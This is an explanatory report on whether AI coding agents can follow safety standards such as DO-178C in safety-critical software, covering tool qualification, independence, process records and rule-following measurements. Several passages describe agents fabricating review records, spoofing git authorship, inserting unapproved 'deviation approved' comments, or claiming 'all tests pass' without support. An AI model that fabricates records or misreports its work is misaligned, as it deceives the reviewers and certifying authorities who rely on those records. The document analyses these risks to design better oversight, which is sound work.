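# How reliably AI agents follow engineering standards in long safety-critical software projects

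## What safety standards require and what a coding agent does

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people. It controls systems such as aircraft, car brakes, railway signals and medical devices. Companies that build it work under safety standards, which set requirements for how they specify, write, check and maintain the code. Regulators and customers will usually refuse a product if its maker cannot show that it followed the relevant standard.

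Coding agents, which are new to this work, are language models that read and edit files, run commands and work through a software task in many steps. Programmers of ordinary software use them daily, and firms in regulated industries now have to decide which parts of their work an agent can take on. That decision depends largely on whether agents keep following the rules when the work runs for weeks across a large body of code. To judge that, an engineer needs to know what a standard requires of a developer and what happens inside an agent during a task.

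### How DO-178C works

DO-178C governs software in civil aircraft. RTCA, an American standards organisation, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, completed it in 2011. Aviation authorities accept it as one way, and in practice the usual way, to show that airborne software is fit to fly. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Holloway and Graydon (2018) trace the series back to 1982 and credit the 1992 edition with the present scale of levels and its tables of objectives. The 2011 revision changed little of this. Its drafters wanted clearer text "without raising the bar", according to Pothon (2012) in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*.

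Before anyone writes code, engineers consider what would happen if each function of an aircraft system failed, and they put each failure into one of five categories. A catastrophic failure kills many people and destroys the aircraft. A hazardous one may kill or seriously injure a few people, or leave the crew unable to do its tasks reliably. Major failures reduce safety margins and add to the crew's workload, minor failures do so to a lesser degree, and failures in the last category have no effect on safety. The category determines the software's integrity level, from A for catastrophic to E for no safety effect. A flight control computer is normally Level A. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) gives passenger entertainment as an example of Level E.

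The level then determines the objectives, which are short statements that must be true of the project. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) reproduces several from a compliance tool, including "High-level requirements are verifiable" and "High-level requirements conform to standards". Umer (2025), in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*, and Ribeiro, Silva and Aguiar (2023), in *Beyond Tradition*, both give totals of 71, 69, 62 and 26 objectives for Levels A to D, and none for Level E. More than half of the 71 concern verification, which means checking that each product of development meets its requirements and standards. Verification can be done by testing, review or analysis, which all count equally. Pothon records that the revisers removed the phrase "testing process" because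 it implied that testing, a part of verification, was a separate process.

The standard also requires independence for some objectives, meaning that whoever produced an item must not be the one who verifies it. Published counts of these objectives differ. A widely reproduced count is 30, 18, 5 and 2 for Levels A to D, while a table by Rapita Systems, a vendor of avionics test tools, lists 33, 21, 8 and 5.

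| Level | Failure condition | Objectives | Verification objectives | With independence (common count) | With independence (Rapita Systems) | Structural coverage by tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 43 | 30 | 33 | MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 41 | 18 | 21 | Every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 34 | 5 | 8 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 9 | 2 | 5 | None |
| E | No effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

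The two counts differ by three at every level, probably because of how each classifies one small group of objectives. An assessor should take the figure from Annex A of the standard, which RTCA does not provide for free. On either count, twelve more objectives need independence at Level A than at Level B, although the total number of objectives rises by only two. Most of the added rigour at Level A therefore comes from independent checking and more thorough tests. The last column, from Umer, shows how much of the code's structure the tests must exercise. MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage) is the strictest of these criteria.

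Under *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the European regulator EASA, the applicant (the company seeking approval) is responsible for satisfying every objective for the assigned level and developing all the "life cycle data" that demonstrate it. Those data include plans, requirements, code, test results, review records and problem reports. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, an applicant first writes five plans, for certification, development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. It also writes three standards, for requirements, design and code. Each project can start from a published industry standard but has to define its own version. The authority commonly audits four times: when the plans are ready, when the team has written and reviewed at least half the code, when it has done the same for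 half the tests, and at the end.

DO-178C does not prescribe a development method, so a team can start coding before it has finished all the requirements. Umer describes a Level A avionics project that worked in short iterations and still met the Level A objectives. The project spent more effort on verification because each iteration changed code and the team had to repeat checks. A coding agent that rewrites files many times a day would run into this extra work sooner. Once a project has approved a version as a baseline, any later change has to go through change control, which includes assessing what the change affects.

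The other relevant standards share this outline but differ in scope, grading and style. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry. It grades them from SIL 1 to SIL 4 and recommends techniques for each grade, whereas DO-178C states objectives and lets the applicant choose the techniques. ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, with grades from ASIL A to ASIL D that depend on how severe the harm would be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how well a driver could control it. IEC 62304 covers medical device software in three classes, A to C. It mostly prescribes the life cycle activities a manufacturer must carry out and sets no fixed criterion for test coverage. The letters are easy to confuse because A is the most demanding grade for aircraft but the least demanding for cars and medical devices.

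### An infusion pump that must stop for air

An infusion pump pushes fluid through a tube into a patient's vein. A large enough air bubble in the bloodstream can kill, so the tube passes through a detector. Take an invented requirement for such a pump, AIR-1: *the software shall stop the pump motor when the air detector reports a bubble above the volume limit, or reports a fault of its own.* A programmer might implement it in the language C like this:

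```c
/* Implements AIR-1 */
bool air_check(uint16_t bubble_ul, bool detector_fault)
{
    bool stopped = false;
    if ((bubble_ul > BUBBLE_LIMIT_UL) || detector_fault) {
        motor_stop();
        stopped = true;
    }
    return stopped;
}
```

Since a failure here could cause death, the software would normally fall into class C of IEC 62304.

A coding standard is a set of rules on how programmers may use a language. C permits many constructions that compile but behave unexpectedly, and MISRA C, the best-known coding standard for safety-related C, restricts them. Suppose the pump project has adopted the rule that every function must have a single exit. The function above complies because it returns only on its last line. If an engineer changed it to return as soon as the detector reports a fault, it would break the rule. The project could still allow this as a deviation, which is a departure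 from the rule with a written record of where it occurs, the reason for it and who approved it.

Traceability means recording two-way links between each requirement, the code that implements it and the tests that check it. AIR-1 links up to the system requirement that the pump must not deliver air to the patient, and down to `air_check` and its tests. The chain is longer under DO-178C. Ribeiro and colleagues describe it as running from system requirements through high-level and low-level software requirements to source code, with a second branch from requirements to test cases, test procedures and test results. Following the links down reveals requirements that were never implemented, and following them up reveals code that no requirement calls for. *CertiA360* (Macedo, Fernandes and Ribeiro, 2025) reports that keeping the links correct by hand is laborious and error-prone in aerospace projects.

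To verify AIR-1, a reviewer reads the function and checks it against the requirement. Someone analyzes how long the motor can take to stop after the detector's signal. Tests then run the function with inputs representing a bubble above the limit, a bubble exactly at the limit, a detector fault, and an ordinary reading.

The independence rule governs who does these things. The variable `bubble_ul` holds microlitres. If the programmer misreads the specification and thinks the limit is in millilitres, the code will let through bubbles a thousand times too large, and a test by the same programmer will probably repeat the mistake and pass. LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a white paper by another tool vendor, says the rule is meant to prevent one misreading from entering both the design and its verification. By its summary of the official supporting guidance, where independence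 applies, someone other than the author of the source code must write the tests based on low-level requirements, but the author may write those based on high-level requirements. The verifier need not work for another company or report to another manager.

The definition in DO-178C, quoted in the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1050 Agile Methodology* (2024), also lets a tool replace the human verifier if the tool achieves equivalence. A project that relies on such a tool may first have to qualify it by producing evidence that its output can be trusted.

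### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a compiler. The program around it, called the harness, gives it tools for these tasks, loads its instructions and manages the text it receives. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents that combine a model with a harness.

When an engineer tells an agent to implement AIR-1, the harness combines its standing instructions, a list of available tools, the project's rules and the engineer's request into one text and passes it to the model. The model's first output will probably be a tool call, such as a search of the code for "detector". The harness runs the search, adds the result to the text and passes the longer text back. The model might then open a file and, in the next round, edit it. Later it calls the compiler and the tests. If a test fails, the harness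 adds the error message to the text and the model produces another edit. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call, usually a summary of the work. A small fix takes a few rounds, and a large feature may take hundreds.

The model's context is the text it receives in each round, and its length is limited. Source files and compiler output fill it quickly. When space runs short, the harness drops older material or replaces it with a summary. The summary may record that the agent changed `air_check` but omit the reason, or it may omit a restriction that the engineer mentioned once in the first hour.

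A session is one continuous run of an agent. Using a model does not change its parameters, so when a session ends the agent keeps only what it or someone else saved to files or other stored memory. A sizable project takes many sessions, so teams keep a context file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of every session. The pump project's file might include the single-exit rule and an instruction to put a requirement number above each function.

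The model receives the context file as part of its text input. The file makes output that follows the rules more likely but does not force the model to comply. The harness can also impose limits in ordinary program code, such as blocking all edits to a certain directory, and these limits hold whatever the model produces.

A coding agent generates its closing summary the same way it generates code. It may write "all tests pass" based on test output earlier in its context, or because such tasks usually end with a sentence like that. A reader who has only the summary cannot tell which.

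### What the code shows and what only records can show

Some requirements of a standard concern the product, such as the rule that a function have one exit. Anybody with the source code can check whether `air_check` complies, now or in ten years, and a static analyser (a tool that inspects code without running it) can check the whole program in minutes. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an agent wrote the function, or how.

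Other requirements concern the process. Suppose the pump project's plan requires a second engineer to review every change before it is merged into the main version of the code. If `air_check` was already correct, its code can be identical with or without a review, so only a record made at the time can show whether the review happened.

Much of DO-178C is of this second kind. *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* (2014) describes it as evaluating software by properties of the process used to produce it. Ideally, according to the paper, one would prove that a process that satisfies the objectives produces correct software. Instead, the standard contains an implicit argument, which Holloway and Graydon wrote out in full. They observe that the argument relies on a separate safety process, sound system requirements and, critically, the integrity of the project's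 data items. They also found it hard to see in the text how the objectives support the conclusion. There is still a practical reason to rely on process, since no feasible amount of testing can show that catastrophic failures are as rare as the tolerated rate of about one in a billion flight hours.

Process requirements mostly concern the order of work and who did it. DO-178C has projects define transition criteria, the minimum conditions for entering each stage of work, so it matters whether AIR-1 was reviewed before or after the coding. Independence depends on who did each task. Ribeiro, Zenha-Rela and Silva (2025) write in *From Waterfallish Aerospace Certification onto Agile Certifiable Iterations* that the main burden of aerospace documentation is showing who did what, when, and to which artifact. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group whose papers have no official force, says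 the evidence should leave no doubt that the team followed its documented verification process and that any departures from it were harmless.

Sorted in this way, some claims that an agent might make about AIR-1 look as follows.

| Claim | Met by | Evidence that does not rest on the agent's word |
|---|---|---|
| `air_check` has a single exit | Product | The source code, through a static analyser or a reader |
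| The motor stops on a detector fault | Product | A fresh run of the test on the delivered code |
| AIR-1 has a test | Product | The trace link, plus a reader's judgement that the test fits the requirement |
| The tests passed before release | Process | A build server's log that names the exact version |
| A second engineer reviewed the change before the merge | Process | An approval with a time, under that engineer's own login |
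| The author of the test did not write the function | Process | Server records of who submitted each file |

An engineer can recheck any of the first three claims at any time. If a project didn't keep the records for the last three, it can't recover them later and has to redo the work.

Human teams can falsify records too, but a person who signs a review form is accountable for it and has some reason to read the code first. An agent can produce a complete review record for `air_check`, with findings, a date and a verdict, in a few seconds without opening the file. The record alone therefore doesn't show that a review took place. Systems that log events automatically as the work happens provide better evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues built tools that monitor each request to merge a change, collect the files, authors and sequence of events, and update the traceability tables from them. They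 developed the tools with aerospace professionals for human teams, and the tools so far cover two of the certification documents.

This helps only if the agent cannot write the log itself. Git, the usual program for tracking versions of code, accepts whatever author name and date the submitter supplies, so an agent with ordinary access could make it look as if a colleague wrote the tests. The author's identity has to come from a login that the agent does not have.

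Independence is also hard to apply to a coding agent, because DO-178C dates from 2011 and defines it for persons and tools. A second session of the same model has no memory of writing `air_check`, but it has the same parameters as the first and may well confuse microlitres with millilitres in the same way. Independence is meant to stop one misreading from getting into both the code and its check, so a new session alone is weak evidence of independence.

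Some items have to be checked in both the product and the project's records. If an agent adds the early return to `air_check`, the code shows that it has broken the single-exit rule. The agent may also add a comment above the line, "deviation 14, approved". A static analyser or a reviewer will find the comment, but it doesn't prove that anyone approved the deviation. To confirm the approval, somebody has to open the project's deviation record and see who signed number 14, and when.

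## Deciding which work an agent may do and what must be checked

Before using a coding agent, a project team has to decide which activities to hand over and who or what will check the results. AI is already common in the development of embedded software, which runs inside devices. Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development* reports a survey by RunSafe Security in which more than 80% of respondents use AI for tasks such as code generation, testing or documentation. Among respondents, 83% have put AI-generated code into production systems, and 93% expect to use more of it over the next two years. Testing and validation was the most common use, at 28%, ahead of code generation at 19%.

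RunSafe sells security products for embedded software, so it benefits if adoption looks fast and the risks look manageable. The article gives no sample size. The code runs in systems including medical equipment, vehicles and power grids, but the figures don't show how much of it is safety-related or at what integrity level. Almost all respondents (96%) were confident that their existing tools would find vulnerabilities in AI-generated code, but this figure doesn't measure how well the tools work.

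*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) proposes that engineers decide separately for each unit of work whether and how to use AI. A single yes or no for a whole project would be too coarse. For each unit, engineers record the requirement, how AI takes part, how the result is accepted, and what happens if the evidence falls short. AI output might have to pass an automatic check or a calibrated statistical test, or an authorised person might have to accept it. AI might only advise the person who does the work. Engineers can also keep an established conventional tool or exclude AI, recording either decision and the reason for it.

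Tan tried the scheme on the structural analysis of a wing spar, dividing the analysis into 17 units. An AI-written program for the part's geometry passed all 23 checks at the first attempt. Some of the calculated stresses looked good but lacked enough of the evidence of accuracy that Tan had specified beforehand, so they went to an engineer for judgement. The trial shows the value of setting the acceptance rule before anyone sees the result, but it is one small case, run by the scheme's author, and did not involve developing safety-critical software.

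### When a tool needs qualification

Safety standards have dealt with a similar question for decades, because compilers, code generators and test tools also do work that people would otherwise do. DO-178C uses tool qualification, the process of obtaining certification credit for a tool on a specific project. Credit means that the certification authority accepts the tool's work as meeting an objective. According to a passage of DO-178C quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, the purpose of qualification is to give at least as much confidence as the processes the tool replaces. A companion document, DO-330, sets out how to qualify a tool.

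The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains when an applicant has to do so. As a procedure, it looks like this:

1. Ask whether the project uses the tool to show compliance with an objective. If it doesn't, the tool needs no qualification.
2. Ask whether somebody verifies the tool's output independently of the tool. If so, the tool again needs no qualification. For a checking tool, this verification has to confirm the activity that the tool took over.
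3. In all other cases, find which of three criteria the tool meets, and combine it with the software level to get the tool qualification level (TQL).

Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software, so they could insert an error. Criteria 2 and 3 cover tools that cannot insert an error but could fail to detect one. Criterion 3 applies if the tool only automates a check, and criterion 2 applies if the project also uses the tool's result to justify dropping or reducing some other activity. For example, a static analyser that replaces a manual check of the coding rules would normally meet criterion 3, but it would meet criterion 2 if the team also cited its results as a reason to run fewer tests.

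| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: miss an error, with other activities reduced | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

These levels appear in a table by Rapita Systems and in the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the American counterpart of EASA's guidance. A TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives of DO-330, while a TQL-5 tool must meet only 14. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, most tools are at TQL-5, where the applicant needs no evidence of how the tool was built. The compiler usually needs no qualification because tests of the finished software verify its output.

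Industries outside aviation can adopt DO-330 in their standards and define their own criteria for choosing the level, according to AdaCore, a vendor of programming tools. ISO 26262 has a separate scheme for cars. An engineer first rates the tool's impact as TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related item nor let one go undetected, and as TI2 otherwise. The engineer then rates confidence that the rest of the process would prevent or detect such a malfunction, with TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium and TD3 for anything less.

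The TI and TD ratings together determine the tool confidence level (TCL). A tool with TI1 or TD1 gets TCL1 and needs no qualification. TI2 with TD2 gives TCL2, and TI2 with TD3 gives TCL3, the most demanding level. The recommended qualification methods also depend on the ASIL. For a TCL3 tool at ASIL D, the standard highly recommends validating the tool or developing it under a safety standard.

IEC 62304 has no comparable levels. An infusion pump maker would instead use ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical devices, which requires manufacturers to validate software used in their quality systems in proportion to its risk.

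### Code, tests and reviews by an agent

Suppose that `air_check`, the function that stops the infusion pump, were Level A software in an aircraft.

If an agent writes the function, criterion 1 applies, because the code becomes part of the product. The agent needs no qualification if people and qualified tools then verify the code as they would verify a programmer's. At Level A that means checking it against its low-level requirements, the software architecture and the coding standard, and running the required tests. Reviewers can do this because they have both the code and the requirements. If the team skipped the review because the agent is usually right, the agent would be much like the Forum's example of a TQL-1 tool, a generator that turns diagrams into Level A source code that nobody reviews against the diagrams.

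Tests written by an agent are not part of the product, so they can't introduce an error into it, but they can fail to detect one. An agent might test `air_check` with a bubble above the limit, one exactly at the limit and an ordinary reading, but leave out the detector fault. All three tests would pass. A reviewer has to work out from AIR-1 which tests should exist, because reading only the existing tests would not reveal the gap. Measuring structural coverage helps, but it cannot show that a test's expected result is right. If the same model also wrote the code, it may have misread the requirement the same way in both.

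An agent that reviews `air_check` in place of a person may output only "no findings". Nobody can check that verdict without reviewing the function again, which would remove the saving. To claim credit for the agent's review, the team therefore has to qualify the agent under criterion 3, or under criterion 2 if it uses the review to justify cutting other checks.

| Use of the agent | Check that avoids qualification | DO-178C Level A without that check | Probable result under ISO 26262 |
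|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code | Full verification of the code by people and qualified tools | TQL-1 | TCL1 with full verification |
| Writes tests | Review of each test, and of what is missing, against the requirements | TQL-5, or TQL-4 if other checks are reduced | TCL1 with a thorough review, otherwise TCL2 or TCL3 |
| Reviews in place of a person | A second full review | TQL-5, or TQL-4 if other checks are reduced | TCL2 or TCL3 |

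The TQL column in the table doesn't show the practical burden, which rises from code to tests to reviews even though the formal level falls. Code has the most demanding level, but a team can avoid qualification by doing verification that the standard requires anyway. With tests, the team has to take more care over what is missing, and with a review it can avoid qualification only by repeating the work.

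An agent can still add comments to a review that a person carries out in full. The project then claims no credit for the agent's part, and the agent needs no qualification. This works only if the person reads the code as carefully as they would if the agent had not reviewed it.

In *Culture Clashes*, a paper for the engineering society SAE, Thomas and Wagner (2026) analyse uses of language models across the engineering life cycle of safety-critical systems. They classify each use by its potential impact, the model's autonomy and the observability of its output, and call this scheme the IAO taxonomy. Observability helps to explain the order above. An inspector can examine source code, but a missing test is harder to notice, and a verdict of "no findings" leaves almost nothing to examine. Thomas and Wagner also compare the safeguards for each use with those for traditional engineering automation.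 They conclude that language models can bring substantial benefits but are a significant source of development risk without safeguards, and they warn against both over-reliance and unwarranted rejection.

The hazard analysis in *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (Zafar, 2025) likewise finds risks both in the tool's behaviour and in how people interact with it. Zafar proposes validation practices and training for engineers, and notes that their effect in real projects still needs empirical study.

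### Why a language model is hard to qualify

TQL-5 has only 14 objectives and does not require the applicant to show how an agent's model was trained, but the applicant must still define what the tool does and show that it does it. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a tool that searches programs for errors by mathematical means, lists the main items that DO-330 calls for: tool operational requirements that describe the intended behaviour and its limits, a verification plan, a process for handling anomalies, and configuration management to ensure that developers use the qualified version.

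The first item is difficult to meet for a language model. The maker of a static analyser can write "report every function with more than one exit" and test that on functions with one, two and ten exits. The equivalent for an agent that reviews code might be "report every way in which the code fails to implement its requirement". No finite set of examples defines that task, so a tester cannot tell when the tests are sufficient. The applicant could narrow the task until someone can specify it, but a conventional program can often do a task that narrow.

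The agent's output also varies. A model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates, and the rest of its context differs between sessions, so it may find a defect in one session and miss the same defect in the next. Passing a test once is therefore weaker evidence for an agent than for a conventional tool, which will normally pass the same test again.

A team could instead measure how often the agent misses defects. Tan cites the rule that if *n* independent trials produce no failure, the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. To show that an agent misses fewer than one defect in a thousand, a team would need about 3,000 independent trials without a miss. The trials would have to resemble the project's real work, and the agent's configuration would have to stay fixed throughout. DO-330 sets no threshold for accepting a tool that is right most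 of the time, so the applicant would also have to persuade the authority to accept this kind of evidence.

Model updates may be the most awkward problem, since the provider of a hosted model decides when to change or withdraw it. Sources differ somewhat on how much work an update causes. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) says that every new version of a tool needs a new qualification. *ESBMC* says only that a release may need one if it changes the tool's capabilities. For tools qualified under the previous edition of DO-178, the FAA asks for a change impact analysis when either the tool or its operational environment changes.

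That analysis could avoid most of the repeated work for a conventional tool. It would be much less useful for a language model, because even the developer of a retrained model cannot list which behaviours have changed. For an agent, "the tool" would presumably include the harness, its settings and the context file as well as the model, and teams often change all of these. A project could freeze them by running a model with published parameters on its own computers. That would deal with the updates, but there would still be no specification and the output would still vary.

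A more promising approach is to leave the agent unqualified and have a qualified tool check its output. DO-330 includes guidance on this arrangement, which suits coding rules and some properties that a proof tool can establish. Tan cautions that such a check is only as good as the written property. For example, a tool can correctly confirm that `air_check` stops the motor above 500 millilitres when the intended limit was 500 microlitres.

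An agent can also write the checking tool, such as a script that finds functions without a requirement number. The script is a conventional program that gives the same answer every time, so the team can state what it should do, test it and qualify it at TQL-5. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1009*, tools used to develop or verify a tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4 also need qualification when nobody verifies their output. This rule doesn't cover tools at TQL-5, so the agent that wrote the script needs no qualification. An agent that wrote a code generator at TQL-1 would need it unless someone verified the agent's output.

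### What regulators and committees have said

Much of what regulators publish about AI concerns AI inside the product, such as a neural network that recognises a runway from camera images and has to behave safely in flight. A coding agent writes code that runs on the aircraft but does not run there itself. Rules about AI in the product therefore give little guidance on whether an agent may write conventional code for the same aircraft.

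The clearest recent statement on AI as a tool is a discussion paper that Europe's aviation regulator wrote for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). In EASA's view, an AI-based tool used by an approved organisation may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If the organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without that verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This essentially applies the existing DO-178C rule to AI. The paper is not binding, and "may not" leaves an authority room to ask for more.

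Most of the same paper deals with AI in aviation systems, as does the proposed third issue of the agency's AI concept paper, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that it will initially limit the criticality level of AI systems. That limit concerns AI that operates as part of aviation, so it doesn't show that EASA would bar an agent from writing Level A code that people then verify.

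The US FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) set an interim policy for the agency's own employees and contractors. It did not address companies seeking approval for an aircraft. The 2017 circular covers the software tools those companies use in general, and its tool qualification rules do not exempt language models.

NASA's *SWE-146* covers automatic code generation in general, but it fits agents well. It requires a project manager to define how the project will validate the generator, which uses are allowed and how the project will verify the generated code. The manager must also compare actual use with planned use, which matters with an agent because an engineer who has permission to use it for drafting tests can have it rewrite a module with one more instruction. A newer topic in NASA's software handbook, *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, recommends keeping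 AI to non-safety-critical applications unless the appropriate authority approves a documented safety case. The topic is mainly about systems that contain AI, but one short passage covers AI tools that assurance staff use themselves and calls for validating both the use and the results.

The US Department of Defense goes further and describes fully autonomous coding agents as not yet ready for mission-critical use in an undated guide to AI code generation. The guide lists Code Llama, a model from 2023, as a current system, so it probably reflects agents much weaker than today's. But the Department prefers assisted use to full automation because of concerns about trust and traceability as well as ability, and better models do not settle the concerns about trust and traceability.

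Rules specific to AI tools are still being drafted. The draft of ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026), workshop slides from ELISA, a Linux Foundation project on Linux in safety-critical systems. The slides also list ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard planned for the end of 2026, but it covers machine-learning components of the product. The European equivalent of DO-330 is being revised, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-117*, gives a target date of 30 June 2029. An aircraft project that starts now should therefore plan on the 2011 rules and raise its use of agents with the authority when it submits its certification plan.

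### Whether to keep agents out of the highest integrity levels

The case for wide delegation starts from how much checking a large project requires. ELISA's *Applying AI to safety critical product development* (2026) argues that manual compliance does not scale, because thousands of documents and code files form tens of millions of pairs that might conflict, and reviewing them by hand would take tens of thousands of engineering days. The arithmetic is right, since 5,000 items form about 12.5 million pairs, but the count overstates the review needed. Most pairs are unrelated, and traceability exists so that reviewers can follow the relevant links. The slides are more persuasive on a narrower claim, that people working alone will miss conflicts between distant parts of a large project.

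Advocates can also point out that DO-178C's requirements do not depend on who wrote the code, so at Level A an agent's error has to get past the same checks as a programmer's. On this view, it would be strange to trust those checks to catch human mistakes but not an agent's.

Opponents doubt that code developed by a language model can satisfy the safety standards at all. A contributor to the System Safety mailing list wrote in July 2025, in the thread *AI Hallucination Cases*, that the "quick answer" is no. This is one person's view, and it fits IEC 61508 better than DO-178C, which leaves the choice of techniques to the applicant. IEC 61508 also requires the people doing the work to be competent, so an assessor may ask how an agent meets that condition.

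A stronger argument for excluding agents is that verification does not catch every error. Suppose programmers introduce 100 errors into a system and verification finds 95, leaving five. If an agent introduces 200 and verification finds the same proportion, ten remain. Even more remain if the agent's errors look more plausible or reviewers become less attentive. Because testing alone cannot prove Level A software safe enough, the case for its safety relies on careful development as well as careful checking. If an agent introduced fewer errors than programmers do, this argument would favor using it, but a project can find out only by measuring the agent on the kind of code the project writes.

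The case for delegating coding to an agent is also weaker at Level A, because most Level A objectives concern verification, and an agent that writes code faster saves no time on those. A team may well accept new risk in the code where failures are most dangerous, yet save little time.

Failures at low integrity levels have smaller consequences, but using an agent there is not necessarily safe, because the assurance that all its work is fully verified is also weakest. Level D has few verification objectives, and none of them requires anyone to review the source code. The FAA does not count the source code as part of the approved design data at that level. A project that does only the required minimum at Level D could therefore ship agent-written code that no person has read.

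A blanket ban above a certain level is simple to enforce, and it makes sense for a team that has no measurements of its agent yet. For other teams, it is better to set limits by how the agent is used. An agent can draft code and tests even at Level A if people and qualified tools do all the required verification and the team has the capacity to do it properly. It should not replace an independent reviewer at any level where the standard requires one, since nobody has a convincing way to qualify it for that role. At Level D, the team should add a source code review, which the standard does not require at that level.

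## Writing the project's rules so that an agent follows them

A team that works under a safety standard has already written down most of its rules in its plans and coding standard. New engineers learn them from those documents, from training and from colleagues who correct their first changes. An agent starts each session without having learned any of them, so every rule has to be in the text that the harness gives the model, or the project has to enforce it some other way.

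Research on the effectiveness of written rules comes from ordinary software, mostly public repositories. None of the studies in this section covers a project under a safety standard.

### How a rule reaches the agent

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) lists six sources of instructions for an agent. The harness maker writes default instructions that users usually cannot change. Whoever sets up the agent can add a system prompt, which defines its role and general behaviour. Each tool has a description of what it does and how to call it. Skills are reusable instructions for a procedure, such as a release checklist, each with its own description. The other two sources are the context file and the user's message.

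An agent may read several context files. *How Claude remembers your project*, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, describes a managed file that a company can install on every machine, a project file that can be kept under version control, and personal files that each engineer can add. The harness joins them all instead of letting one replace another, so two engineers on the same project may be running agents under different rules. Individual settings can exclude some files but not the managed one. A safety project that must show which instructions were in force should keep its rules in the managed or project file, and either ban personal files or store them with its records.

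A rule can also be missing from the agent's context without anyone noticing. Claude Code does not read AGENTS.md unless a CLAUDE.md file imports it or links to it. It loads a subdirectory's CLAUDE.md file only when the agent reads something in that subdirectory. When the harness summarises a long session to save space, it rereads the main context file, but Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) explains that a subdirectory's rules are lost until the agent next works there. An engineer can list the loaded files with a command, which is worth doing before relying on them.

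### What teams put in context files

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2,300 context files from public repositories. According to its main figures, as quoted in *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026), about 70% of the files cover implementation details, 68% architecture and 62% build commands, but only 14.5% cover security. Much of the content is background. *On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests* (2025) reports that half of the Claude Code files it examined contain a system overview, and 15.4% define a role for the agent, such as reviewer.

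Rules inside companies are closer to what a safety project needs. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (Dong, Sampath and colleagues, 2025) analysed 91 rule files from a global technology company. Engineers there wanted agents to follow company style guides and project procedures, check their own work and ask when unsure. Some files only linked to a style guide, while others included its key steps. One rule gave the style of the surrounding code priority over general guides. That rule would be risky in a safety project because an agent working near old violations of the coding standard could copy them.

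### Explicit, actionable and observable

Voria and colleagues apply a useful three-part test to rules. A rule is explicit if the file states it directly instead of implying it through an example. It is actionable if it describes something concrete that an agent can do while changing software. It is observable if someone can check it from the resulting files, without knowing the agent's reasoning or which commands it ran.

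The infusion pump project's context file might contain the sentence "This software is safety-critical". That sentence is explicit but not actionable, because it gives the agent nothing to do. "Run the static analyser before committing" is explicit and actionable but not observable, because the code looks the same whether or not the agent ran the analyser. "End the name of every variable that holds a volume with its unit, such as `_ul`" is explicit, actionable and observable.

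The researchers used a language model to sort the contents of 621 versions of context files, then checked as many of the rules as they could against real changes made by agents.

| Stage | Rules left | Share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate rules found | 14,902 | 100% |
| Explicit | 10,324 | 69.3% |
| Also actionable | 8,726 | 58.6% |
| Also observable | 6,552 | 44.0% |
| Has an accepted checking script | 4,123 | 27.7% |
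| Applied to at least one change | 2,053 | 13.8% |

The observable figure is too high. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that only 27.7% of the genuine rules passed all three parts of the test. Rules about building and running the software were especially likely to fail the last part.

Product requirements can usually be checked from the files, but process requirements such as reviews need their own records. Voria and colleagues advise preferring rules that can be checked from the files, which a safety project can do only in part because it also has process requirements. Anthropic recommends rules "concrete enough to verify" and gives running the tests before each commit as an example. That rule is clearer than "test your changes", but nobody can verify that the agent followed it without a log.

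Voria and colleagues recommend writing each rule as an imperative that covers one behaviour, without phrases such as "when appropriate". This advice is sensible, but their study doesn't show that it makes agents more compliant, because they measured compliance only for rules that already met these criteria. Even among those rules, agents never followed more than a third.

### How often agents followed the rules

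The measurements cover 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex in 268 repositories. For each rule, a language model wrote up to ten checking scripts and ten pairs of example commits, each pair with one commit that obeyed the rule and one that broke it. The researchers accepted a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another script largely agreed with it. They then ran the accepted scripts on the real commits.

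On average, agents followed a rule in 59.8% of the commits it applied to, but few rules were near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the rules every time, 37.3% never, and the other 8.3% some of the time.

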